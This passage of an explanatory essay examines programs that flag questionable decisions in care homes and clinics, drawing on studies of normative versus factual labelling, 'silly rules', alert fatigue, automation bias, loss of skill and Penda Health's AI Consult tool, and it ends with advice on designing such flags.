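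The final check used chance differences in how often triage teams on different shifts sent patients for tests. Patients had little control over which team they met. On average, more testing made no detectable difference, but among high-risk patients, deaths over the next year were about 2.5 percentage points lower on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least. The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. In one of the paper's comparisons, a high-risk patient's chance of a test rose only from 16.8% to 19.9% between these shifts. If that were the whole difference, about four in five of the extra tests would need to have saved a life. The paper's measure probably understates how much the shifts differed, but the estimate still seems high.

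A flag based on usual practice would have missed these errors. If doctors leave 61.7% of high-risk patients untested, leaving one untested gets a departure score of 0.38, while ordering the test gets 0.62. The program would therefore be more likely to flag the doctor who ordered the test. Learning a standard from the people one wants to check has this main weakness, that the standard will not catch any error most of them make.

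The same study shows that doctors often had good reasons based on information the program didn't have. When a doctor did not test a high-risk patient, it was therefore reasonable to question the decision, but only later outcomes could show whether the doctor had been wrong.

### Facts and judgements

Programs that flag rule breaches often learn from examples that people have labelled. A designer might show people recordings and ask whether the carer is blocking the screen, then count every yes as a breach of the rule against blocking it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that treating factual answers as judgments of a breach makes the program too strict.

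The researchers wrote simple codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants only said whether each feature was present in an item, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. Another group read the code and said whether the item broke it. In each setting, 20 people per group judged each of 2,000 items.

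People found fewer violations when they judged the rule itself. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For meals, answers differed significantly on 37.8% of items, and on 63.3% of the items that people disagreed about. Telling the first group what the judgement was for, such as whether a dog would suit a small indoor space, did not remove the difference.

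Programs trained on the factual answers predicted too many violations in all four settings. Suppose 40% of people think a carer broke the rule, but 55% would say that he blocked the screen. A program that goes by the majority would flag him if it had learned from the factual answers, but not if it had learned from people's judgments about whether he broke the rule.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers combined the answers. If people wrongly say yes to 5% of features, three questions produce a false violation for about 14% of items, while a single question about the rule gives them only one chance to be wrong. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because people also consider how serious a case is when they judge a rule. For example, a carer who blocks the screen for half a second has blocked it, but hardly anyone would blame her.

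The obvious remedy is to ask labellers the same question that the flag will answer. Another idea is to train a model on plentiful factual labels and then adjust it with a small number of judgements (Zewe, *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*). The researchers had not yet tested this idea or whether experts such as doctors show the same gap.

### Justified departures and pressure to conform

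Flagging unusual decisions also catches people who have good reasons for them. *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach* acknowledges that unusual care may be intended and justified. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compared chess players move by move with an engine of similar strength and found that departures from the engine's choices sometimes led to better results.

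People whose methods are sound but uncommon have the most to lose, because the program flags them repeatedly. Hauskrecht and colleagues list less common treatments among the causes of their false alerts. In a care home, the program might flag a nurse trained abroad for using a different dressing that works just as well.

Flags can also make a minority practice disappear. Suppose 10% of nurses in a care home use a different dressing from the rest, and half of them switch to avoid the warnings. When the home retrains the program, only 5% use that dressing, and its departure score (the share of nurses who do something else) rises from 0.90 to 0.95. After two more such rounds, only about 1% use it. Nobody has shown that the dressing is worse, and the home now has too few cases to find out.

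The strength of this pressure probably depends on who sees the flags. The pharmacist whose managers told her to spend less time with patients was responding to a target, and a monthly count of flags per nurse could easily become a target too. A nurse who knows her manager sees the count has a reason to follow the program even when she thinks it is wrong.

### Rules that look useless

A program that judges only outcomes may make the opposite mistake and treat a rule as a waste of time because breaking it harms nobody. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that such "silly rules" can serve a purpose for the group as a whole.

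One example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke them over a grill and keep the arrows warm. On nine recorded trips, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that learned only what makes an arrow fly would leave out most of this work. But the one man who makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers, is mocked and does not socialise with the village.

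Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules let people see whether others still enforce rules. In their model, members of a group meet in pairs, and each meeting falls under an important rule or a silly one. A member gains 1 if a bystander enforces an important rule and loses 1 if not. Members gain or lose nothing under a silly rule, but everyone sees whether the bystander would have enforced it. Members update their beliefs using Bayes' theorem and leave if the group no longer seems worth staying in.

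Suppose a new carer puts the chance of support at 40%, as if she had already seen two colleagues who enforce rules and three who don't. An important rule comes up once in her first month, a colleague enforces it, and her estimate rises to 3/6, or 50%. If silly rules had also come up nine times, and colleagues had enforced eight of the ten rules in total, she would have reached an estimate of 10/15, or 67%, at almost no risk.

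In simulations with groups of 100, this worked only when enforcing silly rules placed little burden on members. Groups with many such rules kept more of their members when members wrongly came to doubt that others enforced the rules. They also broke up sooner when enforcement really had become too weak, which spared their members further losses. When the burden of enforcing a rule was greater, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to simulated agents that learn by trial and error, with the result stated in its title.

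This evidence comes from simulated agents, so it does not show that any particular custom in a care home is useful. But it gives designers a reason not to flag a custom as wasteful merely because they can't see its purpose. A program shouldn't enforce the custom automatically either, because if it flagged every breach, staff would see the machine enforcing the rule and learn less about whether their colleagues care. Some silly rules mainly serve to keep people out, as one may have done to the Awá man, and a home may have good reason to drop those.

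### Ignored alarms

People who see many false alarms tend to stop reading alerts, which doctors call alert fatigue. In the earlier example, the program flagged 160 of the 200 errors. If staff checked only one flag in ten, chosen at random, they would find about 16 of those errors.

*Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* describes a hospital program that raised 7,523 alerts about deteriorating patients in about a year, of which the emergency team acted on 14.8%. The alerts were about patients' conditions rather than anyone's decisions, but they took up staff attention just as flagged decisions would. About two-thirds of the false alarms came from mistakes in the records, such as a wrongly entered number, and that proportion fell over the year. A hospital can therefore prevent some false alarms by correcting its data, without changing the model.

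The study found no difference in hospital deaths between periods with and without the program. A correct alert may still change nothing if staff would have noticed the problem anyway or nobody can do anything about it.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Trusting flags too much can be as dangerous as ignoring them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

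When a program flags errors, staff may also mistake the absence of a flag for approval. The program in the earlier example misses 40 errors in 10,000 decisions. If carers check their own work less carefully because they expect a warning, they will make more errors, and the program will miss a fifth of the new ones too.

People's skills may also fade when they get used to working with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced an AI system that points out growths in the bowel, the doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of examinations. Once they were used to the system, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

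Lost skill matters more because people often catch the machine's mistakes. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, staff in an Australian health district said that pharmacists and nurses were the main people who found errors caused by the electronic ordering system. Some added that nurses found this difficult because they had to work out what the doctor had meant to prescribe from what the system showed. A nurse who had stopped thinking about doses would find it even harder.

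### Warnings that helped

Flags can help because people make errors they would gladly correct if somebody pointed them out, and no colleague can watch every decision. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried several ways to flag errors. Its first system gave reminders from fixed decision trees and could not handle the variety of cases its clinicians saw. The company then moved to a language model, which can read the clinician's notes.

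*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluates the resulting tool, AI Consult. AI Consult runs in the background during a visit and shows green when it finds no problem, yellow for advice and red for a possible danger. The study compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, handled by clinicians with or without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

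This is stronger evidence than the hospital studies because it compares what clinicians did with and without the warnings, rather than relying only on experts' opinions of whether the warnings look sensible. The improvement is modest. If clinicians made a diagnostic error in 30 of every 100 visits, a 16% reduction would leave about 25. The reviewers judged written records, so part of the gain may reflect better notes. There was no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI, which supplied the language model, also took part in the research.

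Penda's experience suggests that flagging questionable decisions well takes more than a model. An earlier version of its system had already improved care in some respects, but the company concluded that it also needed to warn clinicians at the right moments without tiring them, and to work closely with them so that they would use the system.

### Designing the flags

A care home should first run the program for a few months without showing its flags. Staff can then review the flags and count how many were right. They should also review some unflagged decisions to learn what the program misses. This takes patience because missed errors can be rare. In the earlier example, the 9,350 unflagged decisions contain 40 errors, so a random sample of 500 would include about two.

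When the home switches the flags on, each one should show why it was raised, because staff need to respond differently to a decision that few carers make, one that seems to break a rule and one that may harm the resident. The home could show possible harm at once and collect suspected breaches for a weekly discussion. It could keep merely unusual decisions off the screen unless something else about them looks wrong, so that staff see far fewer warnings about things like blankets.

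A carer who disagrees with a warning should be able to say why in a few words and carry on. Typing "She was falling" takes three seconds and gives the program an example of when breaking the rule is justified. If carers keep giving the same reason, the rule probably has an exception that the recordings didn't show. Somebody should still read a sample of these answers, because people in a hurry may type anything to get rid of a warning.

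Carers can limit over-reliance by entering their own decision before they see the program's assessment. They may still change their decision to match it, but there will be a record of how often they do and whether they were right the first time. Regular shifts without the program would show whether they can still manage alone. Where a missed error could kill someone, the home should keep the second human check and use the program in addition to it.

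Managers should not use the number of flags to judge individual staff. They can look at totals for the whole home, which are enough to show that two medicines look too alike or that evening shifts are too busy. Where a flag is based on outcomes, the home also needs evidence that acting on it helps residents. It could introduce the flags in one wing before another and compare residents' outcomes in both.
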